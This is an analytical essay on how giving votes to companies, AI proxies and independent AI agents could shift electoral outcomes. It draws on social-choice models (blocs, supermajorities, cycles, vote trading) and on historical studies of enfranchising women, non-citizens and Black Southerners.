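# Political outcomes when electorates include artificial agents with different values

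## What it means for artificial agents to be part of an electorate

An electorate is everyone who has the right to vote in a given decision. In public elections it consists almost entirely of human beings, and past disputes over the right to vote were mostly about which human beings should have it. Software that can weigh options and act on its conclusions is now another possible kind of voter. Here, an artificial agent means any non-human system that makes decisions or in whose name somebody casts votes, which includes both companies and AI systems.

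Suppose a housing cooperative gives one vote to each of its 100 adult residents and to each of the 40 AI agents that look after its heating, repairs and accounts. All 140 vote on what to do with the courtyard, and the result binds everybody. The residents care about children, quiet and parking, while the agents reliably prefer whatever costs least to maintain. How far does the decision move from what the residents would have chosen by themselves, and do the residents who lose still have a reason to go along with it? The same questions arise for a town, an online organisation or a state.

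### How an artificial agent gets a vote

The cooperative's agents vote on their own behalf, which is rare in practice. Agents can also join an electorate in two other ways, which work quite differently.

The oldest route is through a legal entity, where a company or trust holds the vote and a person casts the ballot for it. Companies and trusts already vote this way in some public elections, such as those in Fenwick Island, Delaware. An AI system could join an electorate the same way if it ran the company. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill for "non-human corporations" run by AI, although the bill would still require a human administrator to oversee operations, as CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* explains. Several US states have banned legal personhood for AI, but Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola point out in AI Frontiers'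 *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) that these bans do not address whether a non-person may run a corporation. If a country let AI run companies, a town there that let companies vote could end up with AI systems in its electorate without having decided to enfranchise them.

A proxy agent is an AI system that votes on behalf of a particular person and is meant to follow that person's views. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes how one might work. The proxy would learn from the person's voting history and past conversations, decide on its own when their position is clear, and ask them when it isn't. In the most extreme version, millions of proxies would debate and vote in a single legislature. The excerpt treats AI advice on how to vote as a near-term prospect and AI voting as much more speculative.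 It also warns that a proxy could extrapolate badly from one question to another, lean towards the views of the company that built it, or be hacked.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people help divide a budget among AI safety priorities using three procedures. In the first, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

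The same researchers ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people, and these are less comforting. An agent pulled the final budget closer to its owner's wishes when the owner told it to write longer messages or to cooperate less, and the choice of underlying model mattered too. So two people with one proxy each may not have equal influence. (An AI writer drafted the final budget in these experiments and nobody counted votes, so they bear on how well a proxy represents someone more than on voting proper.)

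Chatbots that give voting advice show how a proxy could fail, although their users still fill in the ballot themselves. The Dutch data protection authority tested four of them before the country's October 2025 election. AFP's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reports that they often recommended the same two parties whatever the user had asked. A proxy with that fault would vote according to the model's bias rather than its owner's views.

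An independent artificial voter, like the agents in the cooperative, votes according to its own values and not on anyone else's behalf. The nearest real example is SKAI, an AI system that Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, presented in October 2025 as a voting member of its board of directors. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a system built on a Kazakh language model that analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI's vote covers strategic and financial decisions.

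By early January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven items on the agenda. The fund's managing director for digitalisation, quoted in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), said it had voted in favour on practically every item, as had the other members. One might expect this from a system that works from the board's past decisions, and it leaves some doubt about whether SKAI is independent in more than form. Its vote also carries little weight. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven people besides SKAI, so if all of them vote and a simple majority decides, SKAI's vote can matter only when the seven split four to three.

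An AI agent's seat on a company board may not be lawful in Kazakhstan. The country's financial regulator wrote that only a natural person can sit on the board of a joint-stock company, whoever owns the shares, in a reply published by an association of minority shareholders in January 2026. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* also reports the regulator's view that an independent director must exercise professional judgement and bear personal responsibility. Outside company boards, the online organisation Arbitrum has given votes to AI agents.

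As of December 2026, no state is known to let an AI system vote in its own right in a public election. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, guarantees the vote to "every citizen", as quoted in OSCE's *International Standards of Elections*. This guarantee is a minimum, since a state may also enfranchise people who are not its citizens, so the real barrier to AI voters is national and local law. Wyoming's election code is typical in requiring a voter to be a citizen, a resident and at least 18. OSET Institute's *AI Serving Elected Office* describes it as doubtful at best that VIC, a chatbot that Victor Miller of Wyoming had put forward for office, could meet any of those conditions. Alexander and Caviola also note that US law does not currently treat AI systems as legal persons.

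Albania's government has had a "virtual minister" called Diella since September 2025, but Diella does not hold public office. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind it, and the court rejected their request in October 2026. The court stressed that the use of AI cannot create or transfer public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). Its full reasoning, summarised in Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), describes Diella as a platform for processing procurement data, with no legal personality. The decrees never made it a member of the Council of Ministers.

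### Measuring what the artificial voters change

The effect of 40 extra votes depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns individual votes into a collective decision. Under majority rule, a proposal passes if more than half of those voting support it. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, often two thirds, which protects existing arrangements against narrow or temporary majorities. In a secret ballot, nobody can find out how a given voter voted, so nobody can punish or pay for the choice.

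In the courtyard example, 100 residents and 40 agents vote by majority rule on whether to build a playground. The residents vote 54 to 46 in favor, but all 40 agents vote against because playgrounds need upkeep, so the proposal fails by 86 votes to 54. The humans-only result is what the human voters alone would have decided under the same rule, which here is to build the playground. Divergence is the difference between the actual result and the humans-only result.

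To work out the humans-only result, one removes the votes of independent artificial voters and companies, but keeps any vote a company's owner holds as a resident. A proxy agent votes in place of a human, so one replaces its vote with the one its owner would have cast. Any difference that proxies make to the result therefore comes from misrepresenting their owners.

This baseline isolates the effect of changing who belongs to the electorate, because the rule, the question and the human votes stay fixed. Using it does not require assuming that the humans are right. One could calculate a men-only result for any election in which women vote, and it would sometimes differ from the real one, but few people would take that as an argument against women's suffrage. Whether a given amount of divergence is objectionable needs a separate argument.

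Under a secret ballot, no one can tell which votes the artificial agents cast, so unless officials count those votes separately, the humans-only result has to be estimated from surveys or simulation. Human votes also may not stay fixed when artificial agents take part. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people changed their policy views after every procedure, and changed them more when they argued with the AI agents directly than when an agent spoke for them. If artificial voters also campaign, they will change how some humans vote, and subtracting the artificial votes will miss that effect.

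People who worry about divergence may have in mind a result that most humans oppose or, much worse, a result that no human wants. The failed playground is an example of the first, since 54 residents wanted it, though the other 46 are content. The second could happen if the cooperative dropped the yes-or-no vote and adopted whichever plan got the most votes. Suppose the residents split 38 for a playground, 34 for a garden and 28 for parking, while all 40 agents vote for bare concrete. Bare concrete wins, although no resident voted for it. A united minority of agents can produce this result when there are several options on the ballot, whereas in a yes-or-no vote under majority rule they would have to outnumber the residents to pass something every resident opposed.

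Under a supermajority rule, agents can change the result even when they vote with the human majority. Suppose the cooperative needs a two-thirds vote to amend its constitution, and 60 of the 100 residents are in favour. The amendment would fail if only residents voted. If all 40 agents also vote for it, it passes with 100 of 140 votes, about 71%. Most of the residents wanted this result, but the other 40 lose the protection that the two-thirds rule gave them.

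### Values, disagreement and the reasons of the losers

This section assumes that the agents have values. In a modest sense, an agent has values if its choices are stable across many questions. One could test this by giving an agent a long series of choices between two outcomes, then repeating them with the wording and order changed. If its answers stay the same, and if it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, then a ranking summarizes its choices and predicts its vote on a new question. If its answers change with the phrasing, it doesn't have values in this sense, even if it can explain its choices fluently.

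The distinction affects election outcomes. If the 40 agents had voted on the playground by tossing coins, their votes would mostly have cancelled out, and the playground would have failed only about 13 times in 100. Because they share a stable preference against it, they defeat it every time. Voters who vote the same way, whether by agreement or because they are alike, form a bloc, and there is reason to expect AI systems to do so. Anthis and colleagues cite findings that leading models reflect a fairly narrow set of human values, and that agents assigned different political positions drift towards the model's own leanings as they debate.

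This definition leaves open whether an AI system is conscious. Consciousness may matter a great deal to whether an AI system is owed a vote, but it doesn't change how much a vote affects the result. A company, for example, is not conscious, yet it can favour lower property taxes year after year, and a ballot cast for it counts the same as it would if the company were conscious.

The residents disagree about values too, and they did so before any agents arrived. Parents want somewhere for their children to play. A nurse on night shifts wants to sleep during the day, and a man who walks with difficulty wants to park near his door. They may agree on every fact about cost and noise and still disagree, because each puts a different thing first. Value pluralism, as the term is used here, means this condition: voters hold different and sometimes irreconcilable values. (Philosophers also use the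 name for a thesis about values themselves, that there are many and that no common scale ranks them. One can accept the description of the voters and reject the thesis.)

If only the residents vote and they choose the playground, the nurse loses. She may still think she ought to accept the result, because her vote counted as much as anyone's, the people who outvoted her will hear the same noise, and next year she may be on the winning side of a different vote. The decision is legitimate in the sense that it gives those who lost a reason to accept it.

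If the agents vote as well and the parents lose, the parents can object that 40 of the votes against them came from systems that will never need to sleep, park or play in the courtyard, even though the votes were counted honestly under the usual rule. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, quoted in EODS's *Areas of assessment*, makes "the will of the people" the basis of government authority. This does little to help the parents, because they dispute who belongs to the people. Theories of legitimacy differ on whether a fair procedure is enough to answer them or whether the voters must also share something beyond that.

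## A model town: how many artificial voters it takes to change a result

How often people end up in the parents' position depends on how many artificial voters there are, what they want and which voting rule is used. To keep the arithmetic simple, this section uses an invented town with 10,000 human voters, where all the artificial voters are independent. Unless stated otherwise, everyone votes, and for the option they actually prefer.

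### A yes-or-no vote

Let H be the number of human voters and N the number of artificial ones. A share p of the humans supports a measure, with p above one half, and a share q of the artificial voters supports it, with q below one half. The measure gets pH + qN votes and needs more than (H + N)/2. Rearranged, it passes only while the human surplus above one half, (p − 1/2)H, is larger than the artificial voters' shortfall below one half, (1/2 − q)N. So it fails once

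N/H > (p − 1/2) / (1/2 − q).

When the two sides are equal the vote is a tie, which also defeats a measure that needs more than half.

Suppose 55% of the humans and 10% of the artificial voters want a swimming pool. The threshold is 0.05/0.40 = 0.125, or 125 artificial voters for every 1,000 humans. In the town that means 1,250 of them, at which point the pool has 5,500 + 125 = 5,625 votes out of 11,250, exactly half. (By the same formula, eight of the cooperative's 40 agents would have been enough to stop the playground.)

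The table gives the number of artificial voters per 1,000 humans that produces a tie.

| Humans in favour | No artificial voters in favour | 10% in favour | 25% in favour | 40% in favour | 49% in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 20 | 25 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 55% | 100 | 125 | 200 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 60% | 200 | 250 | 400 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,250 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

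As q approaches one half, the artificial votes cancel each other out and the threshold rises without limit. A huge population of divided agents can therefore matter less than a small one that agrees. Unanimous humans lose only if the artificial voters outnumber them. If most artificial voters also support the measure, it passes whatever N is. N and q are both uncertain for real AI systems, since N could grow very fast if a system can be copied, and q has to be measured.

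The formula counts only people who vote. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) gives the turnout in a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau as 1,703 out of 14,310 eligible voters, and describes this as low but normal for votes of that kind. With that turnout, 213 agents, only about 1.5% of the eligible population, could tie a yes-or-no vote that humans would have passed with 55%. AI proxies could instead vote for the absent people. The same paper used more than 50,000 AI personas to estimate how absent voters would have voted in 363 scenarios, and found that errors in the estimates could upset results under standard majority voting much more than under a fairer method.

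A supermajority rule offers some protection. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) studies votes infiltrated by fake or duplicate accounts ("sybils"), but the arithmetic is the same if the extra voters are there legally. If artificial voters make up a share σ of the electorate and everybody votes, requiring more than 1/2 + σ/2 of the votes ensures that no change passes if most humans oppose it. With 1,250 agents, σ is one ninth, so a change needs more than 6,250 votes (55.6%). Even if every agent supports it, more than 5,000 humans must also vote for it.

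The rule stops agents from forcing a change on humans, but it doesn't stop them from blocking one. If all 1,250 agents oppose a change, more than 6,250 humans have to support it, so the rule would make the swimming pool harder to build. Once there is one agent for every two humans, even unanimous humans can't pass anything that the agents oppose, and Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule could keep both guarantees with that many agents. With 1,250 agents, keeping both guarantees also requires more than 62.5% of the humans to vote, because the absent ones might all have been against the change. If the absent humans think like those who vote, a turnout just above 25% is enough.

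### A choice along a scale

Many decisions involve choosing an amount rather than yes or no. Say the town has a budget surplus to divide between parks and a bigger power grid. We can represent the split as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means everything goes to parks and 1 means everything goes to the grid.

The standard result here is the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the theorem assumes the options lie along one line, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. It also assumes an odd number of voters, who choose between pairs of options by majority rule. The favourite point of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, then beats every other option. Against any option further right,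 for example, the median voter and everybody to the left prefer the median point, and together they are more than half.

Now spread the humans' favourite points evenly from 0 to 1 and put every artificial voter at 1. Half of all the voters must lie below the median m, and everyone below it is human, so mH = (H + N)/2. That gives

m = 1/2 + N/(2H),

until N equals H and the median reaches 1. With 1,250 agents the town spends 56.25% of the surplus on the grid rather than 50%. With 5,000 it spends 75%, and with 10,000 it spends everything. There is no threshold to cross, because the very first agent moves the result slightly. If people prefer whichever option is closer to their own favourite, about 53% of the humans would rather go back to an even split in the first case, 62.5% in the second and 75% in the third.

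How extreme the agents are makes little difference. If they all wanted 0.7 instead of 1, the median would move exactly as before until there were 4,000 of them, and then stay at 0.7.

How the humans' preferences are spread matters much more. N agents at one end move the median past N/2 humans, which changes the result more when those humans' preferences are further apart. In a polarised town where 5,100 people want to spend 20% on the grid and 4,900 want to spend 80%, the humans alone choose 20%. Adding 201 agents at the top end moves the median to 80%.

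A town could in principle cancel out the agents' votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes Hervé Moulin's idea of phantom voters, which are fixed votes that a voting rule adds to the real ones. If 1,250 agents vote for 1, adding 1,250 phantom votes for 0 brings the median back to one half. But then there would be little point in giving the agents votes, and the phantoms would distort any decision where the agents wanted something else.

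### What a bloc is worth

A town deciding whether to let agents vote doesn't know how its people will vote on next year's questions. Theorists of voting power often deal with this by treating each person's vote as a coin flip. A bloc decides a vote if it could have changed the result by switching sides.

If 10,000 people vote by flipping coins, the margin between yes and no has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100 votes. A bloc of 200 artificial voters decides the result whenever the humans' margin is under 200, or two standard deviations, which happens about 95% of the time. In half of those cases most of the humans voted the same way as the bloc, so the bloc, with only 2% of the electorate, changes the result about 48% of the time. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) derives the general approximation that a bloc of m among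 n voters is decisive with probability 2Φ(m/√(n − m)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Blocs also take power away from everyone outside them. In one of Gelman's examples, nine committee members vote by coin flip, and each is decisive 27.3% of the time. If three of them agree to vote together for whatever most of the three prefer, each of the three is decisive 39.1% of the time and each outsider 15.6%. The outsiders then have a reason to form blocs too, but once everyone is in a bloc of three, each member is decisive only 25% of the time, less than when there were no blocs. Human blocs like these tend to be unstable, partly because members sometimes have to vote against their own views. Copies of one AI system with the same values would never have to, so I expect their bloc to last longer.

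The coin-flip assumption fits real elections poorly. If it were true, quadrupling the number of voters would halve the typical percentage margin, so large elections would be extremely close. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, checked this against US presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000. Their best-fitting curve implies that quadrupling the voters cuts the margin by only about a fifth, and they found a similarly weak relationship in US legislative elections and European national ones. They attribute this to events such as recessions and scandals, which move many voters in the same direction at once. When they removed the national swings from the presidential data and shuffled congressional districts between states at random, the margins matched the coin-flip pattern almost perfectly.

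If the share of humans voting yes instead varies around 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the standard deviation of the margin is about 1,000 votes rather than 100. Gelman and colleagues mention this model as a simple first improvement, though they consider it still too limited. A bloc of 200 decides the result about 16% of the time and changes the humans-only result about 8% of the time. It would need nearly 2,000 members to decide the result 95% of the time.

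Defenders of the coin-flip measure reply that it was never meant as a forecast. Dennis Leech argues that every combination of votes should count equally because each voter has the right to choose freely. Gelman and colleagues, who quote him, answer that treating voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. This seems right, and it matters for the town because the coin-flip model makes a small bloc look about six times as powerful as the model with swings does. The lower figure is an average, though, and 200 votes would still decide most results on questions that reliably split the town evenly.

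### Three options and the order of voting

With three options, artificial voters can leave the town without a clear winner. Suppose a district with 65 human voters has an ageing data network that it can leave alone (L), mend (M) or replace (R). Forty people want to spend as little as possible and rank L over M over R. The other 25 rank M over R over L. L wins, beating each of the other options by 40 to 25.

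The district then enfranchises 35 agents that help run the network. They rank R over L over M, because a half-mended network would leave them with two incompatible systems. In pairwise votes, L now beats M by 75 to 25, M beats R by 65 to 35, and R beats L by 60 to 40. Whatever the district chooses, a majority prefers another option, a pattern called a majority cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

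The humans' rankings were single-peaked, as the median voter theorem requires. This means the options can be ordered L, M, R so that each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. With three options, such an order exists only if there is an option that nobody ranks last, which goes in the middle. No human ranks M last, but 40 rank R last and 25 rank L last. The agents rank M last, so once they are included, every option is some voter's last choice and no such order exists. Had the agents ranked R over M over L, M would have beaten both other options and the district would have chosen the compromise. The cycle comes from the agents' second choice, which a survey of first choices would not record.

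A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the district votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the options determines the result. The last column shows what happens if all voters look ahead to the second vote and are willing to vote against their favourite in the first.

| First vote | Second vote | Result if everyone votes sincerely | Result if everyone looks ahead |
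|---|---|---|---|
| L against M | winner against R | R | M |
| M against R | winner against L | L | R |
| R against L | winner against M | M | L |

Foresight changes which order produces which result, but a chair who knows how people will vote can still get any of the three. A chair who favours the 35 agents can get R with a proper majority at each step, even though all 65 humans prefer M to R.

Changing the voting rule helps less than one might hope. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet five conditions at once. The method must accept any combination of individual rankings and must always produce a ranking without cycles. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must too. How the collective ranking orders two options must depend only on how people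 rank those two. Finally, no person can be a dictator, someone whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Pairwise majority voting fails the second condition. The Borda count, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, never cycles but fails the fourth. In the enlarged district it gives L 215 points, R 195 and M 190, so L wins. The 65 humans alone would have chosen M, by 155 points to L's 145, so the agents have again changed the result, this time without getting their own favourite. Plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, also fails the fourth condition, though here L wins with or without the agents.

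Electorates made up only of people can also produce cycles. But a town whose people all judge an issue along the same line, such as cost, never has the combinations of rankings that produce them. Agents that judge the issue differently might introduce those combinations. It is hard to say how often this would happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cycles should be common in large electorates if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Some evidence from organised deliberations also suggests that discussion makes people's rankings more nearly single-peaked.

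### Trading votes across issues

A minority that would lose each vote if it were held separately can still win by trading votes. Suppose a district has 45 residents in the valley, 30 on the hill and 25 agents, and votes on two proposals. One would subsidise electricity for the agents' servers, and the other would pay for a bus up the hill. The agents care a lot about the subsidy and mildly dislike paying for the bus, while the hill residents care a lot about the bus and mildly dislike paying for the subsidy. The valley residents want neither.

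| Proposal | Sincere vote | Vote after the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised electricity | 25 for, 75 against | 55 for, 45 against |
| Hill bus | 30 for, 70 against | 55 for, 45 against |

If the agents and the hill residents agree to support each other's proposals, both pass. The humans alone would have rejected both, and none of them wanted the electricity subsidy.

Whether the humans are worse off overall depends on how much the bus is worth. Suppose each proposal that passes leaves every human who doesn't want it 1 unit worse off. If the bus is worth 3 to each hill resident, they gain 2 each after subtracting their loss from the electricity proposal, or 60 in total, but the valley residents lose 2 each, or 90 in total, so the humans lose overall. If the bus is worth 6, the hill residents gain 150 in total and the humans come out ahead. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*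 (2024) reviews the research and likewise finds that it is equally easy to construct trades that help a group and trades that harm it, including some that leave everybody worse off. This can happen when three groups make three deals, one for each pair, and each deal gives both partners 1 unit but takes 3 from the third group. Each group then gains 2 from its own deals and loses 3 from the deal between the other two.

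The valley residents could counter the trade by offering to vote for the electricity subsidy if the agents drop the bus. The valley would then have one unwanted proposal instead of two, and the agents would get their subsidy without paying for anything else. All 75 humans could instead agree to reject both proposals, but then the hill residents would have a reason to go back to the agents. The result is again a majority cycle. Early theorists hoped that vote trading would eliminate such cycles, but later work quickly refuted this.

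Casella and Palfrey (2019) proved that when voters trade votes on several yes-or-no issues, some finite series of trades always leads to a stable allocation of votes. If any group of voters is free to make a deal, the final result also can't be one that every voter would want to swap for another. But the agents are voters too, so most of the humans could still want to reverse the result.

Any such deal depends on trust, since each side must vote against its own preference on one issue, and under a secret ballot neither can check that the other did. Agents might be easier to trust, because 25 copies of one system could vote as a bloc, whereas thirty hill residents each have to keep their word separately. The agents' operator might also be able to prove in advance how they will vote.

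## What happened when the vote was extended to people with different priorities

In the model town, the options on the ballot stay the same whoever can vote. Real parties consider who can vote before they decide what to offer, so a new group can change policy even if its ballots never decide a contest. Lott and Kenny (1999) note in *Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?* that exit polls suggest Bob Dole would have won the 1996 US presidential election, carrying 31 states, if only men had voted. But this result removes only the women's ballots. Both candidates had still spent the year campaigning for women's votes, so we can't infer from it what American government would be like if women had never had the vote.

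To estimate the whole effect, researchers look for natural experiments, reforms that happen to create groups they can compare. They compare how policy changed in places that gained many new voters with how it changed in places that gained few or none. The difference is the effect of the new voters if policy would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups. Most of the doubts about these studies concern this assumption.

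### Sweden's non-citizens, 1976

In 1975 the Swedish parliament voted unanimously to let foreign citizens who had lived in the country for three years vote in municipal elections. More than 210,000 of them, or 3.5% of the electorate, could vote for the first time in 1976. Their share ranged from 0.17% to 14.69% across municipalities.

*Inclusion and Public Policy* (Vernby 2013) compares Swedish municipalities, which all had to let non-citizens vote but differed in how many foreigners already lived there. Comparing places that choose to enfranchise non-citizens with places that refuse can mislead, because those that choose to are unlikely to be typical. The Swedish reform avoided this problem by giving municipalities no choice. Spending on education and on social and family services rose substantially where non-citizens made up more than a negligible share of the electorate. The main doubt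 is that the reform applied to every municipality, leaving none without it for comparison. Towns with many immigrants may also have had more young families, and so might have spent more on schools anyway.

*The redistributive effects of enfranchising non-citizens* (Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Sánchez-Pagés and Solano-García, 2023) tested whether votes were the cause by comparing two groups of municipalities. In 56 of them, the winning side's margin in 1973 had been smaller than the non-citizens' share of the electorate in 1976. The other 220 served as the comparison group. In Ale, for example, the left had won by 51.1% to 48.9%, and non-citizens made up 6.47% of the 1976 electorate, enough to reverse the result if they all voted the other way. In Arvidsjaur, the left had won by almost 36 points and non-citizens made up 0.32%.

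After the 1976 election, the average local income tax rate rose from 14.6% to 15.7%. In the 56 close municipalities, each additional percentage point of non-citizen voters was associated with a further tax increase of about 0.07 percentage points. At that rate, the non-citizens in Ale would account for just under half a percentage point of the increase there. In the other 220 municipalities, the share of non-citizen voters made no measurable difference.

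This looks more like the model town's yes-or-no vote, where newcomers change nothing until they outnumber the margin, than its choice along a scale, where every new voter moves the result slightly. A party with a 36-point lead can ignore a few new voters. But part of the effect may have begun before the reform. Between 1974 and 1975, taxes in the close municipalities were already rising faster where more foreigners lived. The difference was roughly half as large as after the reform, and the statistical evidence for it is weak.

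The non-citizens were as likely as Swedes to have a job, and their median income was 93.3% of the Swedish median, so poverty probably doesn't explain why they wanted higher taxes. However, the largest age groups among foreigners were children and adults under 40, which fits Vernby's finding that the extra money went partly to schools.

### Women's suffrage in the United States

Twenty-nine US states let women vote before the Nineteenth Amendment gave them that right nationwide in 1920. Of the other 19, seven approved the amendment and 12 had suffrage imposed on them. Lott and Kenny used these different dates to study state budgets from 1870 to 1940. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, for changes that affected the whole country in a given year, and for factors such as age, illiteracy and manufacturing employment.

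Women's suffrage raised the share of adults voting by an estimated 17.9 percentage points at once and 33 points after 45 years. The effect grew because many older women never took up the vote and younger women gradually replaced them. Based on how much state spending rose with turnout, suffrage increased spending per person by an estimated 14% immediately and 28% after 45 years. The 28% figure is less certain because women in only about four states had been voting for that long by 1940. State governments were also small at the time, accounting for around a tenth of all government spending.

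For a given increase in turnout, government spending rose nearly four times as much in the 12 states that had women's suffrage imposed on them as in the states that accepted it willingly. Lott and Kenny take this as strong evidence that the votes themselves affected spending. If a changing political climate had produced both suffrage and bigger government, spending should have risen only in the willing states.

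But the same estimates weaken their general claim. In the 36 willing states, the effect on spending was too small to distinguish from zero. The 12 unwilling states all enfranchised women in the same year, and eight had belonged to the Confederacy, so anything else that raised Southern budgets in the 1920s could look like an effect of women's votes. Lott and Kenny also found no significant rise in spending on education, social services or highways, the three categories they could follow over the whole period.

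*What do women want?*, a study of 46 countries, found that women's suffrage did not, on average, raise social spending or total government spending. It tries to isolate the part of suffrage's timing in each country that came from its spread around the world rather than from domestic politics, and attributes earlier findings of bigger government to a failure to separate the two. It also notes that those findings are puzzling because women tended to be more conservative than men in the first half of the twentieth century.

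Evidence on children's health is more convincing. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) compared the dates of state suffrage laws with sudden changes in legislators' votes, health spending and child deaths. After women gained the vote, legislators' voting changed immediately and local spending on public health rose sharply. The money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns, soon after bacteriology had shown why boiling milk and washing hands saves lives. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15%.

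An early draft of the study, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), estimates that public health spending rose by roughly 20%. It also reports that child mortality didn't start to fall faster just before the suffrage laws took effect, and that the laws affected only deaths from infectious childhood diseases such as diphtheria and diarrhoeal disease. Unlike in Lott and Kenny's spending estimates, the effects didn't differ between states that adopted suffrage willingly and those that didn't. These findings support the claim that women's votes changed how governments spent their money better than the claim that they made governments bigger.

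The new voters also influenced moral legislation. Lott and Kenny found strong evidence that women's suffrage led states to prohibit alcohol, and women had led the campaign for prohibition. A man who wanted to keep drinking could object that prohibition was worse than a change in his taxes.

### The Voting Rights Act

State rules still kept many Black women from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, as Moehling and Thomasson (2020) point out in *Votes For Women*. Seven Southern states required a literacy test, which local registrars used to turn away Black applicants regardless of education, including some with doctorates. The Act banned these tests in the South. Between 1964 and 1968, Black registration rose from 33.8% to 56.5% in those seven states and from 60% to 71.4% in the four Southern states without tests.

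Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, studied state funding for local governments between 1957 and 1982, nearly three quarters of which was for education. They first checked whether counties with larger Black populations received a bigger share after 1965 than before. Those counties might have gained anyway, for instance because of school desegregation, so the researchers then subtracted the corresponding change in the four states without literacy tests.

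Counties in the seven states gained an additional 5% in state money per person for every ten percentage points of Black residents in 1960. The average county there gained 12.4%. Turnout and the share of Black teenagers enrolled in school also rose in these counties. The version published in 2014 likewise reports larger increases in turnout and transfers. Conversely, when Southern states took the vote away from Black citizens in the late nineteenth century, funding for Black schools fell sharply.

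The two groups of states were not perfectly matched. The average county was 29% Black in the seven states and 15.3% Black in the other four, and child poverty was higher in the seven. The federal government also began sending money for poor school districts in 1965, and some of it passed through state accounts. Cascio and Washington adjust for child poverty to account for this, and their result holds when they make the groups more alike. They also give more weight to counties with more people. If every county counts equally, the effect shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. They defend the weighting by arguing that new voters have more power where there are more of them, which seems reasonable, but the finding still rests mainly on populous counties.

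### When newcomers are few, and when they are many

In the Swiss canton of Grisons, each municipality decides whether foreigners may vote in local affairs. *Power Sharing at the Local Level* found that municipalities with a larger share of foreign residents were less likely to allow it. Foreigners therefore tend to get the vote where they can change the least. A study comparing policy before and after the decision could easily find no effect in those municipalities, but that would be weak evidence about places with many foreigners.

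Few foreigners hold office in Switzerland either. The think tank Avenir Suisse surveyed municipalities that let foreigners stand for election. The 317 that replied had 148 foreigners in legislative posts and 19 in executive ones, according to its *Passive voting rights for active foreigners*.

About eight million Germans expelled from territories further east settled in West Germany after the Second World War, increasing its population by almost 20%. In some counties they made up more than 40% of the inhabitants. They were much poorer than the locals but, as German citizens, could vote from the moment they arrived. *Immigrant Voters, Taxation and the Size of the Welfare State* (2018) found that cities that received more of them raised some taxes, kept them higher and shifted their spending.

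It is hard to say how much of this was due to the newcomers' votes. A city that takes in thousands of destitute families has to spend more whether or not they can vote. Sweden's 1976 reform is more informative because the main change was that non-citizens could vote. They were already living there, paying taxes and sending their children to school.

### Why politicians responded before the newcomers held office

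In these cases, policy usually changed before newly enfranchised people elected members of their own group to change it. White politicians redirected the money in the South during the years that Cascio and Washington studied, when the region had no Black governors and very few Black state legislators.

The median voter theorem suggests why. Suppose two parties compete mainly over how much to tax and spend, and both have settled near the middle of the electorate. When a group that wants more spending gains the vote, the middle shifts toward more spending. If only one party adjusts its programme, it will probably win, so both have a reason to adjust. If both do, policy changes whichever party wins, even if neither increases its share of the vote.

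Sweden fits this account fairly well. The left's share of the vote fell slightly in 1976, from 47.3% to 46.9%, even though taxes rose. Non-citizens may still have favoured the left if Swedish citizens moved away from it. American women voters also fit the account. *A Century of the American Woman Voter* (Cascio and Shenhav, 2020) found that in the early years women cared about different issues from men but divided their votes between the parties in much the same way.

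This makes divergence hard to measure. If officials had subtracted the Swedish non-citizens' ballots, they might have found the same winner in most places and concluded that the reform had changed nothing. The same could happen with artificial voters. If both parties promised cheap electricity for data centres, the humans-only result would be identical to the actual result because no party was offering an alternative.

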